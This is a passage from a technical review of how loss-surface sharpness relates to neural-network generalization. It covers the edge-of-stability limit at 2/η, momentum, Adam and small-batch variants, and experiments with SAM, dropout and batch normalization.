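The most direct challenge comes from *Rényi Sharpness*, which proposes a measure of how unevenly curvature is spread over the directions in a layer. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the same 56 ImageNet transformers and the same 72 CLIP models. They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup and strong augmentation, the comparison in which the correlation had disappeared when the models were pooled. They report that Rényi sharpness correlated strongly and consistently in all three cases, while the older measures again did poorly.

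Rényi sharpness has an adjustable order α that determines how much weight the largest eigenvalues get. Zhang and colleagues tried many values of α and plotted the one with the highest correlation. They similarly chose the best of 13 radii for the competing SAM-type measures. They also computed Rényi sharpness on selected layers, such as the last layer for the CLIP models and the last two for the ResNets. Such selection raises correlations, although it is unlikely to produce a strong correlation across 56 models if none exists. They found that α = 0.5 and α = 1.5 work well across tasks, so a later study could fix α and the layer in advance and test the measure on new models.

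Their target was also different, since they predicted the gap between training and test loss. That gap depends on how confident a model is when it makes mistakes, so a measure could predict the gap well but not which model makes the fewest mistakes. The result therefore doesn't contradict Andriushchenko and colleagues' finding about test error, but it does suggest that the Hessian contains information that λmax and the trace don't capture.

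*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) reports that, on a grid of 1,152 models, a measure that adds up sharpness on mini-batches over a series of steps correlated with the generalization gap much more strongly than worst-case and adaptive sharpness did. But the grid mixes architectures, which don't share a loss surface, so part of the correlation may come from architectural differences.

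In *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), sharper models tended to make more errors on unseen collections of recordings, the opposite of the CLIP result, though the strength of the relationship varied between datasets. Some of the models were trained with SAM, and these were generally flatter and also generalized better, so the difference between models trained with and without SAM may account for part of the positive correlation between sharpness and error.

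Chen and colleagues propose that sharpness measures how strongly a network's output reacts to small changes in its input, rather than how well the network generalizes. The first layer of a network multiplies the input by weights, so for a single weight w and input x, the output is g(wx) for some function g. Its derivative with respect to x is w·g′(wx), and its derivative with respect to w is x·g′(wx). These differ only by the factor w/x, so a network that reacts little to changes in its weights also reacts little to changes in its input, unless the weights are large. At a minimum with zero squared loss, the Hessian trace is the average squared size of the derivatives with respect to the weights, so a low trace limits the sensitivity to inputs.

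Chen and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness correlated positively with a normalized version of this sensitivity across 181 pretrained vision transformers. They computed sharpness with squared loss, although the models had been trained with cross-entropy. Low sensitivity can make a classifier more robust to small disturbances but doesn't guarantee correct predictions, which would explain why sharpness tracks test error in some settings and not in others.

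### Language models

There is less evidence on language models. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size each for SGD and SGD with momentum, and 36 combinations for AdamW, where they also varied weight decay. The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not reliably track the gap between training and test performance, and with AdamW the correlation was strongly negative.

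Tuci and colleagues propose the sharpness dimension, a measure that uses the whole Hessian. At learning rate η, one step of gradient descent multiplies a small difference between two copies of the weights by |1 − ηh| along a direction with curvature h, so the difference grows if this factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. We sort the logarithms of these factors from largest to smallest and add them until the next one would make the total negative. The sharpness dimension is the number of logarithms added, plus the total divided by the absolute value of the next logarithm. For logarithms of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, the running totals are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, so the dimension is 2 + 0.2/0.4 = 2.5.

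Smoothed estimates of this quantity had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across the three optimizers. However, the formula contains the learning rate η, which also varied between runs, so the measure may rank the runs partly by their learning rate. In an earlier experiment with a five-layer network on MNIST, the sharpness dimension outperformed the other measures when the whole grid was pooled, but performed about the same when learning rate and batch size were considered separately. The sharpness dimension also takes a lot of computation because it requires an estimate of the entire spectrum.

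Flat language models and other sequence models may also fail to generalize at all, which would count against the weak hypothesis. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic sometimes memorize the training examples first and learn the general rule much later, a delay called grokking. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) reports that several architectures trained on such tasks with SAM but without weight decay ended up much flatter and still only memorized the training examples.

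We know very little about how sharpness relates to generalization in the largest language models. GPT-2 is a small model that can overfit a small text such as WikiText-2, whereas developers train large models on so much text that the gap between training and test loss matters much less. Most fine-tuning of large models uses far smaller datasets, often with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. According to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), researchers have barely discussed this relationship for LoRA.

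## How the learning rate sets sharpness during training

In the correlation studies, networks trained with higher learning rates tended to be flatter, even when measured by adaptive sharpness. For λmax, the main reason is that gradient descent can't settle where the curvature is too high for its step size. In ordinary training, λmax tends to rise until it reaches the limit set by the step size and then stay near it.

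### The limit at 2/η

Suppose the loss along one direction is λx²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum. The slope is λx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the distance by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1:

| Curvature λ | Factor 1 − ηλ | Effect of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | the distance shrinks by 20% |
| 10 | 0 | the step lands on the minimum |
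| 15 | −0.5 | the step overshoots and ends half as far away on the other side |
| 20 | −1 | the weight jumps back and forth at a constant distance |
| 21 | −1.1 | the weight jumps back and forth, 10% farther each time |
| 100 | −9 | the distance grows ninefold |

The distance shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1. For positive curvature, that means λ < 2/η.

With many weights and a quadratic loss, the distance to the minimum along each eigenvector of the Hessian changes independently, and the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. The steepest direction therefore determines whether training is stable. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic loss that has eigenvalues 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the distances in these two directions by −0.8 and 0.91,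 and training converges. At η = 0.11, the factor in the steep direction is −1.2, so training diverges even though the distance in the other direction still shrinks.

In the two-weight network with output ab and target 1, λmax at a minimum is a² + b². With η = 0.1, the stability limit 2/η is 20. Near (1, 1), where λmax is 2, each step multiplies the output error by about 0.8, and training converges. Near (10, 0.1), where λmax is about 100, each step multiplies the error by about −9. Training that starts at (10, 0.101), with an output of 1.01, produces outputs of 0.91, 1.81 and −6.28 over the next three steps and then diverges.

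The limit alone does not explain why λmax would end up near 2/η, since any smaller value is also stable. In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-Parameterized Learning* (2018), Wu, Ma and E proposed that this kind of instability steers training away from sharp minima. According to Cohen and colleagues, the 2018 paper also reported the puzzling result that λmax was approximately 2/η after full-batch training, not just below it.

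### Sharpening up to the limit

Cohen and colleagues measured λmax throughout full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units. At η = 2/600, the stability limit 2/η is 600, and λmax stayed below it for the whole run. Apart from a brief dip at the start, λmax rose until the network reached 99% training accuracy. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

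At η = 0.01 the limit is 200, and λmax reached it partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, a little farther each time. The oscillations were at first too small to matter and the loss kept falling, but after about 215 steps it spiked. On a quadratic loss the run would have diverged, but here the loss came down again and kept decreasing, unevenly from step to step but steadily over longer stretches. During this time λmax hovered at 200 or just above it. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

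They found the same behavior in eleven small architectures on the 5,000 images, with squared and with cross-entropy loss. It also appeared in networks with batch normalization, in a transformer trained on WikiText-2, and in standard VGG and ResNet networks on all of CIFAR-10. Like the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the next few rose until they leveled off near 2/η.

Two further experiments show how the learning rate affects sharpness. In the first, the learning rate was held at η = 2/200 until λmax settled at its limit of 200, and was then cut to 2/300. λmax began to rise at once and stopped only when training was back at the edge of stability, now at 300. In the second, a VGG network was trained with steps small enough to follow gradient flow, and λmax rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least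 16,622 steps. The same network trained to completion in 329 steps at η = 0.16, where the limit is only 12.5. The choice of learning rate can change the sharpness of one network on one dataset by a factor of more than 100.

It is less clear why sharpness rises. Cohen and colleagues did not know, and they did not claim that λmax is connected to generalization. Li, Wang and Li (2022), in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory*, partly explain the rise for squared loss. They observed that λmax (strictly, a close stand-in for it) and the size of the last layer's weights usually rise and fall together. When the outputs are smaller than the labels, training increases the size of these weights, which makes the outputs larger. Larger last-layer weights also amplify any change in the earlier layers, so the loss becomes more sharply curved in those layers' weights.

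### Why training does not diverge

A quadratic approximation of the loss predicts divergence when λmax exceeds 2/η, so explaining the edge of stability requires the next term in the expansion, the cubic one. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) derives an explanation from this term. Let x be the displacement from a point where λmax is exactly 2/η, measured along the direction of greatest curvature, and let y be the amount by which λmax exceeds 2/η. Near that point, let p be the rate at which gradient descent raises λmax, and let q be the squared length of the gradient of λmax. During training, x and y go through a cycle.

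1. **Sharpening.** While x is small, each step raises y by about ηp.
2. **Growing swings.** Each step multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy). Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. **Correction.** At distance x up the valley wall, the loss is higher by about λmax·x²/2. This extra loss is smaller where the valley is less steep, so its gradient pushes the weights toward flatter ground. Each step now changes y by η(p − qx²/2), and λmax falls once |x| exceeds √(2p/q).
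4. **Recovery.** When λmax drops below 2/η, y is negative and the swings shrink. The correction fades with them, and sharpening resumes.

Training continues much as usual in directions other than the sharpest one. Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the path stays close to that of gradient descent on the same loss constrained to λmax ≤ 2/η. A swing of size x along the sharpest direction adds about x²/η to the loss, which accounts for the spikes in the loss.

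We can follow the correction exactly in the two-weight network, where the output error is r = ab − 1. One step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², so each swing brings the two weights closer in size. Among the minima with a given value D = a² − b², λmax is √(D² + 4), which falls as D shrinks. Suppose η = 0.1 and training starts at (a, b) = (4.5, 0.23), close to a minimum with λmax of about 20.3. The error starts at 0.035 and grows by about 3% per step, with alternating signs, to a peak of about 0.2. By then the swings have moved the weights to a flatter part of the valley, so they die out and training settles at a minimum with λmax of about 19.7.

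The correction fails when sharpness is too high. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Lewkowycz and colleagues that, in a two-layer linear network with one training example, training diverges if sharpness exceeds 4/η. At η = 0.1 that bound is 40, so training recovers from an initial λmax near 20.3 but not from one near 100.

Damian and colleagues' proof assumes progressive sharpening and allows only one unstable direction at a time, although in real networks several eigenvalues gather near 2/η. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening*, object that such assumptions are hard to verify. They also cite a proof that, in very simple networks, the set of stable points can be disconnected, in which case the constrained path can't lead smoothly to zero loss.

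Liu and colleagues prove the whole cycle, including the sharpening, for a network with three weights. Its output is a(bx₂ + cx₁), and the target is x₂. The other input, x₁, is irrelevant to the target but has a variance V of at least 100. To fit the data, training has to raise a and b until ab = 1. But the curvature in the direction of c is Va², so it grows as a does. Once that curvature passes the stability limit of 2/η, c swings back and forth, and the resulting errors push a down again. After training has come near the edge of stability, λmax stays between 1.5/η and 4.71/η, and at the end it is at most about 2/η. The proof needs suitable starting weights and a cap on the size of c. Liu and colleagues chose this model because earlier work had traced the oscillations in image classifiers to large features that are nearly unrelated to the labels, such as the background color of a photograph.

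Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why training should reach 2/η from an arbitrary starting point. The argument is a piece of bookkeeping. Let d be the change in the weights in one step, and let κ be a weighted average of the curvature along that step. Since d = −η∇L, the change in the loss is

−‖d‖²/η + κ‖d‖²/2 = −(‖d‖²/2)(2/η − κ)

Adding this up over all steps gives the total change in the loss, so

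average κ, weighted by ‖d‖² = 2/η − 2 × (total drop in loss) / (sum of ‖d‖²)

The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so if the weights keep moving and the sum of squared steps keeps growing, the average curvature must approach 2/η. With η = 0.5, the limit is 4, and if the loss falls by 1 while the squared steps add up to 20, the average curvature is 3.9. Litman tested this on a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the same η, and both κ and λmax leveled off near 4.

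The result does not establish how long training stays near the limit or how fast the loss falls there. It is also weak for a run that converges smoothly, because the steps shrink toward zero and the sum of their squares is small. The proof requires a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks unless we smooth them.

### Momentum and Adam

Few people train with plain gradient descent, and adding momentum changes the limit on λmax. With momentum, each step follows a running sum of gradients, v ← βv + gradient, where β is often 0.9. At the edge of stability, successive gradients along the direction of highest curvature alternate in sign, so the sum is about 1 − β + β² − … = 1/(1 + β) times the latest gradient. This makes the effective step smaller and raises the limit to 2(1 + β)/η. For Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights, the limit is 2(1 + β)/(η(1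 + 2β)). Cohen and colleagues confirmed that λmax rises to these values in full-batch training and levels off there. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the limit is 380 for standard momentum and about 136 for Nesterov momentum, compared with 200 without momentum.

Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, showed that the limit then applies to the preconditioned Hessian, the Hessian after the same division. Its largest eigenvalue rises to

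2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

which is 38/η for the usual β₁ = 0.9, and levels off there. The extra factor 1 − β₁ appears because Adam averages gradients where ordinary momentum adds them up. They found the corresponding plateau for eight adaptive methods, including AdamW and RMSProp. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives the same limit and reports that, in a one-dimensional example, crossing the threshold for the preconditioned Hessian accurately predicts when the loss spikes.

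The ordinary λmax is not limited in the same way. For a single weight with η = 0.001, the limit on the preconditioned curvature is 38,000. If recent gradients are around 0.01, the preconditioned curvature is 100 times the ordinary curvature, so the ordinary curvature can reach 380. If the gradients grow to 0.1, it can reach 3,800. Steeper regions tend to produce larger gradients, so Adam shortens its steps there and can move farther into them. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found that λmax usually kept rising after the preconditioned value had leveled off. When they froze the division factors partway through training and used them to train a network from scratch, λmax mostly stopped rising at the edge. They also cite an earlier finding that a VGG network trained with an adaptive method ended up 40 times as sharp as one trained with SGD.

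Comparing λmax between SGD and Adam networks therefore mixes two different limits. This may partly explain why the correlation between flatness and test accuracy weakened when Zhang and colleagues changed the optimizer.

### Small batches

With SGD, full-batch λmax levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches give lower values. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a quantity that does reach the limit. They call it batch sharpness, and define it as

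batch sharpness = E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²]

where g is the gradient on a random batch B, H_B is the Hessian of the loss on the same batch, and E is the average over batches. It measures the curvature that each step actually meets, on the batch that produced the step.

Batch sharpness can exceed λmax, as an example with two losses, x² and y², shows. The average loss (x² + y²)/2 has curvature 1 in every direction, so λmax = 1 and full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 2. With batches of one example, each step moves along x or y, and the sampled loss has curvature 2 in that direction. Batch sharpness is therefore 2, and SGD is stable only up to η = 1. At any given learning rate, the full-batch curvature limit for single-example SGD in this example is half the limit for gradient descent.

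Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. Batch sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered there at every batch size, while λmax stopped rising at the same time but at a lower level. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch mid-training made the loss spike, after which batch sharpness returned to its limit and λmax ended lower. If λmax were what limits training, the changes should not have had these effects, because λmax was below both the old and the new value of 2/η.

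They also tested the common idea that noise itself drives SGD to flat minima. They compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus random noise, which in some versions had the same variances as SGD's noise. With generic noise, λmax still rose to about 2/η. It settled well below that only when the noise came from reweighting the training examples, which made the curvature as well as the gradient vary from step to step. This qualifies Keskar and colleagues' explanation that noisy steps push the weights out of sharp valleys.

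Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended the self-stabilization account to explain the gap between λmax and 2/η. Noise in the gradient keeps the weights swinging along the steepest direction even when λmax is below the limit. The swings push λmax down, as before, so the balance between sharpening and correction comes at a lower value. If σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction, the predicted level is

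λmax ≈ 2/η − ηqσ²/(4p)

with p and q as above. Their measurements on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where the limit is 200, were as follows.

| Network | Batch | λmax after leveling off |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | all 5,000 images | 207.8 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 | 207.4 |
| Fully connected | 50 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | all 5,000 images | 202 |
| Convolutional | 50 | 131 |

Since σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size, the gap should be too. In the fully connected network, the gap shrank somewhat faster, as the batch size to the power −1.27. Andreyev and Beneventano found no single power law across their settings. The theory assumes moderate noise, so it may describe medium and large batches better than very small ones.

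Momentum complicates the picture. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that with small batches it lowers the limit. Batch sharpness then levels off near 2(1 − β)/η, because when batch noise dominates, momentum acts on stability like a larger learning rate, η/(1 − β). With large batches it levels off near the full-batch values. For η = 0.005 and β = 0.9, their formulas give:

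| Method | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| SGD without momentum | 400 | 400 |
| SGD with momentum | 40 | 760 |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 40 | about 271 |

On 8,000 images, "small" meant at most 16 examples, and a good deal of practical CIFAR-10 training falls in the wide range between the two regimes. For a single weight whose curvature varies between batches, with mean h and variance s², they derive the largest stable learning rate:

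1/η_max = h/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2h(1 − β))

When the curvature h is 100 on every batch, momentum of 0.9 raises the largest stable learning rate from 0.02 to 0.038. But when h varies across batches with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, the same momentum lowers the largest stable rate from 0.01 to 0.0019.

As a test, Andreyev and colleagues interrupted a run with a batch size of 16, η = 0.004 and β = 0.9, where the small-batch limit on batch sharpness is 50. Raising β to 0.95 lowers that limit to 25, and raising η to 0.0067 lowers it to about 30. Either change caused a loss spike, after which batch sharpness settled at a lower level. However, they have not proved that batch sharpness governs stability with momentum. Like most work on the edge of stability, theirs covers small image classifiers, and batch sharpness takes too much computation to track in large models.

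### When λmax is not at the limit

The rule describes networks still training at a fairly high, constant learning rate. The sharpness of a finished network may be far from 2/η.

With a very small learning rate, training ends before λmax reaches the limit. The VGG network would not have reached its limit at any rate below 0.0009. With Adam, the preconditioned λmax also sometimes levels off below 38/η at extremely small learning rates.

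On some tasks, some networks never become sharp enough for the learning rate to limit their sharpness. Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wider networks, shallower networks and easier tasks. In the limit of infinite width, under one standard way of scaling the weights, the Hessian hardly changes during training and there is no progressive sharpening.

With cross-entropy loss, λmax typically drops at the end of training, even with the learning rate unchanged, because the loss flattens as the network's predictions become more confident. Two networks trained at the same learning rate can therefore end with quite different values of λmax if one trained for longer.

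Learning-rate decay matters most in practice because most training schedules lower the rate, either in stages or smoothly toward zero. A cut raises the limit, and λmax begins to climb toward it. But in their SGD experiments, Andreyev and Beneventano found that λmax leveled off lower than in a run that used the smaller rate from the start. At a rate of 0.0001, the limit is 20,000, and few networks will reach it in the remaining steps. The final λmax therefore depends on the whole schedule, including the high rates early on.

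Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, mapped these cases and found three regimes by sweeping the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ upward, over about seven orders of magnitude, for ten versions of SGD, most of them with some form of momentum. They trained a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps with batches of 4,096. To compare optimizers, they multiplied each learning rate by how much the optimizer amplifies a constant gradient, a factor of 1/(1 − β) for ordinary momentum.

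| Learning rate | Final λmax | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Low | falls as the rate rises, and ends below its starting value | hardly changes |
| Middle | rises with the rate | falls faster and faster |
| High | inversely proportional to the rate | follows the edge of stability |

In the low and middle regimes, the curves for all ten optimizers nearly coincided, and their shape depended on the network. In the high regime, different networks trained with the same optimizer fell on the same line. Lee and Lee also point out that progressive sharpening doesn't always happen. If the learning rate is so high that the limit lies below the untrained network's λmax, λmax has to fall.

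The study covers one dataset, three small networks and one large batch size, and it leaves out Adam. The boundaries between the regimes will differ in other setups, but a higher learning rate does not always give a flatter network, since in the middle regime it gives a sharper one.

### What λmax measures in a learning-rate sweep

Most sweeps of practical interest fall in the high regime, since lower rates train slowly. In that regime, the learning rate mostly determines λmax. For example, if we train one network with full-batch gradient descent at rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and stop before any late drop in λmax, it will end near 200, 100 and 50. If test error falls as the rate rises, τ between λmax and test error is 1, and λmax looks like an excellent predictor. If test error rises with the rate, as can happen when we fine-tune a pretrained model and test it on unfamiliar data, τ is −1.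 λmax has the same values in both cases, and we could have predicted them from the learning rates before training.

This fits the grid of Jiang and colleagues, where sharpness predicted the effect of the learning rate hardly better than the learning rate itself did. However, their best measure was a scaled worst-case sharpness, and the argument from 2/η doesn't apply to it directly. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same adaptive sharpness, but of these two points, gradient descent at η = 0.1 can stay only at (1, 1). The 2/η limit applies to λmax, so it doesn't by itself explain why adaptive sharpness falls as the learning rate rises.

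Varying batch size and momentum as well doesn't remove the problem, because these settings move λmax through the same stability limits.

Full-batch runs at the edge of stability with the same learning rate η all have λmax close to 2/η, whatever their architecture. The remaining differences, such as 207.8 versus 202 in the two networks that Liao and colleagues trained, come from details of the oscillation, and there is no reason to expect them to track test error.

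## Experiments that change sharpness on purpose

Sharpness and test error may be correlated only because the learning rate affects both. To test this, we can change training in a way that lowers sharpness, keep everything else the same, and see whether test error falls. If low sharpness makes networks generalize, lowering it by any method should reduce test error, unless the method also does harm in some other way.

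No training method changes only sharpness. A method could lower test error by 1 point by making the network flatter and raise it by 1 point through a side effect, and we would see no change. An experiment with one method measures only the sum of the two effects. We can learn more from several methods, because their side effects differ while any effect of sharpness should appear each time.

### Raising the learning rate at two batch sizes

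Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, trained VGG-11, a convolutional network with 11 layers of weights, on CIFAR-10. They used SGD without batch normalization, at constant learning rates from roughly 0.0001 to 0.1. Every run stopped at 99% training accuracy, and every setting used the same five sets of initial weights.

With batches of 100 images, higher learning rates gave lower λmax and higher test accuracy, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. With batches of 5,000, λmax still fell as the learning rate rose, staying close to the stability limit 2/η, but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving. The benefit of a higher learning rate shrank gradually as batch size increased, through intermediate sizes up to the full training set, and sometimes a higher learning rate reduced test accuracy.

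Small-batch networks are flatter overall, so Kaur and colleagues tested whether flatness might still help, but only once λmax is low enough. They compared small-batch and large-batch networks with similar λmax, and the small-batch networks had much better test accuracy.

### Keeping the ratio of batch size to learning rate fixed

Practitioners often follow the linear scaling rule, multiplying the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. As long as the batches stay fairly small, the network then generalizes about as well as before.

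The ratio matters because it sets the amount of noise over a given stretch of training. The random part of one step has a variance proportional to η²/M, where M is the batch size. If the learning rates of successive steps add up to T, there are T/η steps, and the total variance is proportional to

(T/η) × (η²/M) = Tη/M

So the noise depends only on the ratio of η to M. Hoffer and colleagues' square-root rule instead keeps the noise in each step constant. The table shows three settings from the experiment with M/η = 20,000, for one pass over 50,000 images.

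| Batch size M | Learning rate η | Steps | Sum of learning rates | Steps × η²/M | Limit 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 500 | 2.5 | 0.000125 | 400 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 250 | 2.5 | 0.000125 | 200 |
| 500 | 0.025 | 100 | 2.5 | 0.000125 | 80 |

The three settings have the same noise but different stability limits. Kaur and colleagues found that λmax was lowest at the highest learning rate throughout training, while the final test accuracies were about the same. Across the runs at this ratio, the final λmax ranged from roughly 100 to 250. The result also held at a ratio of 10,000 and in a 32-layer residual network without normalization.

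This experiment isolates the effect of λmax better than the others, because λmax changes about twofold while the noise, which also influences test error, stays the same. Flatness could still have a benefit here only if some side effect canceled it almost exactly, in two architectures and at several ratios.

### Dropout and batch normalization

Kaur and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST and varied the dropout rate from 0 to 70%. More dropout generally gave lower λmax. Test accuracy improved slightly up to a rate of about 20%, then fell. With batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, the network with 70% dropout was flatter than the one with 10% dropout but less accurate. Too much dropout may damage a network in ways that outweigh any benefit of flatness, so this result is weaker evidence than the fixed-ratio one, but it shows that we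 can't choose a dropout rate by looking for the lowest λmax.

By contrast, batch normalization changed accuracy while leaving λmax almost the same. When trained with the same learning rate and batch size, VGG-11 networks with and without it had similar λmax at most learning rates, because the stability limit applies to both. The normalized networks were more accurate at high learning rates and less accurate at low ones, even though they were slightly flatter at low learning rates with small batches.

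The finding that higher learning rates don't help with large batches applies only to some architectures. Networks with batch normalization did gain accuracy from higher learning rates at a batch size of 5,000. λmax fell in networks both with and without batch normalization, but only the normalized ones improved, so the fall in λmax can't be enough to explain the gain.

The networks are small, with test accuracies of roughly 70 to 80% on CIFAR-10, and the experiments cover only λmax. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that other measures, such as the Hessian trace, may behave differently.

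### Training for flatness with SAM

SAM aims at flatness directly. Each update has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on the current batch.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖, and compute the gradient there.
3. Return to w and take an ordinary step using the second gradient.

In symbols,

w ← w − η∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖)

Since every update needs two gradients, SAM takes about twice as much computation per step as SGD.

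For small ρ, the gradient at the uphill point is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian. The second term is the gradient of ρ‖g‖, so SAM roughly minimizes the loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient. The added term penalizes slope, although Foret and colleagues started from an objective that also includes curvature.

Curvature matters because the weights never come fully to rest. Suppose the loss along one direction is λx²/2. The uphill point is ρ farther from the minimum, so the gradient there is λ(x + ρ) for positive x. If we use this gradient to update x, the weight ends up jumping between x and −x, where

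x = ηλρ/(2 − ηλ)

With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the jumps reach 0.0005 from the minimum in a valley of curvature 2, and 0.05 in a valley of curvature 100. As in the edge-of-stability regime, large jumps push the weights toward flatter regions.

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derive a limit on λmax for SAM with small batches. If SAM stays near a minimum, then

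λmax ≤ (MΓ/(2ρη²))^(1/3)

where Γ is an upper bound on the average length of the gradient. Doubling ρ lowers this limit by about 21%, and doubling η lowers it by about 37%. The proof uses squared loss and a linear approximation of the network near the minimum. To test the prediction, they trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100 with two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 values of ρ. In all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, larger ρ tended to go with lower λmax.

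SAM also improves accuracy. Deng and Pang report the following averages.

| Network | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.18% | 96.74% | 79.89% | 81.08% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.93% | 97.52% | 82.56% | 84.71% |
| PyramidNet-110 | 97.10% | 97.65% | 83.38% | 86.06% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SAM also lowered λmax from 290.5 to 166.6. So SAM makes networks flatter by this measure and more accurate, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts.

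### What SAM's gains say about flatness

If lower λmax caused the gains, SAM should help whenever it lowers λmax. Kaur and colleagues tested this on VGG-11 without batch normalization by raising ρ from 0 to 0.1. λmax fell with batches of both 100 and 5,000, but accuracy rose only with batches of 100. With batches of 5,000, it stayed the same or dropped slightly. A residual network without normalization behaved the same way with batches of 1,000. SAM did improve the accuracy of VGG-11 with batch normalization at a batch size of 5,000, though they ran that experiment with only one random seed.

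The difference between batch sizes may come from the kind of sharpness that SAM reduces. It reduces m-sharpness for m = 5,000 with batches of 5,000, and for m = 100 with batches of 100. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, studied why SAM generalizes better when it computes the perturbation on fewer training points, and concluded that the benefit probably comes from a better objective. On this view, low m-sharpness for small m helps generalization, and λmax on the full training set is the wrong quantity to measure. If so, the large-batch failures are evidence against λmax but not against every form of flatness.

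SAM may also improve test accuracy by changing what a network learns first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, analyzed two-layer convolutional ReLU networks on data that mix useful features with noise. They proved that a network trained with SAM learns less of the noise early in training, which leaves it better able to learn the features. They consider explanations based on the Hessian insufficient because the loss in their setting isn't smooth. Their proof covers only one model of the data.

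Deng and Pang also pooled all the settings for each architecture in the 900 networks and compared peak test accuracy with (M/(2ρη²))^(1/3), the part of their limit that depends on the training settings. The rank correlation was about 0.91 for both architectures. Settings that allow a higher λmax therefore tended to give better accuracy, the reverse of what we would expect if lower λmax caused better generalization. This may be partly because the grid includes very large values of ρ, which Deng and Pang found can hurt accuracy. But the result shows again that turning up the settings that lower λmax doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

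### When the flattest networks memorize

The experiments so far leave open whether SAM would succeed if it reached the flattest possible network. We can't identify that network for VGG-11, but we can in small artificial problems. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied one such problem in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. Each input is a list of d numbers, each −1 or 1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss and measured sharpness by the Hessian trace. They used SAM with one example at a time because their earlier work showed that this version favors a low trace.

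The outcome depended on small details of the architecture.

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest networks generalize? | Does SAM find a network that generalizes? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes, under a strict condition on the training set | Yes |
| Bias terms in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

Flatness provably helps when the network has no bias terms. Once the number of training examples n is somewhat larger than d, every such network with the lowest possible trace has a test loss of at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Without bias terms, a low trace forces the weights to be small, which limits how complicated the function can be.

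A bias term is a constant added to a hidden unit's input. It lets the unit stay at zero until the input passes a threshold, so a unit can respond to one training example and ignore every other input. We can then build two very different networks:

- **A memorizing network** has one hidden unit for each training example. It gives the right answer on those examples and outputs 0 for everything else.
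- **A generalizing network** has four hidden units, one for each combination of signs of the first two entries. It gives the right answer on every possible input.

The trace can't tell them apart. For a network that fits the data exactly, the trace is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. In both networks, exactly one hidden unit responds to each training example. Call its output h and its outgoing weight a. The squared length of the gradient is then

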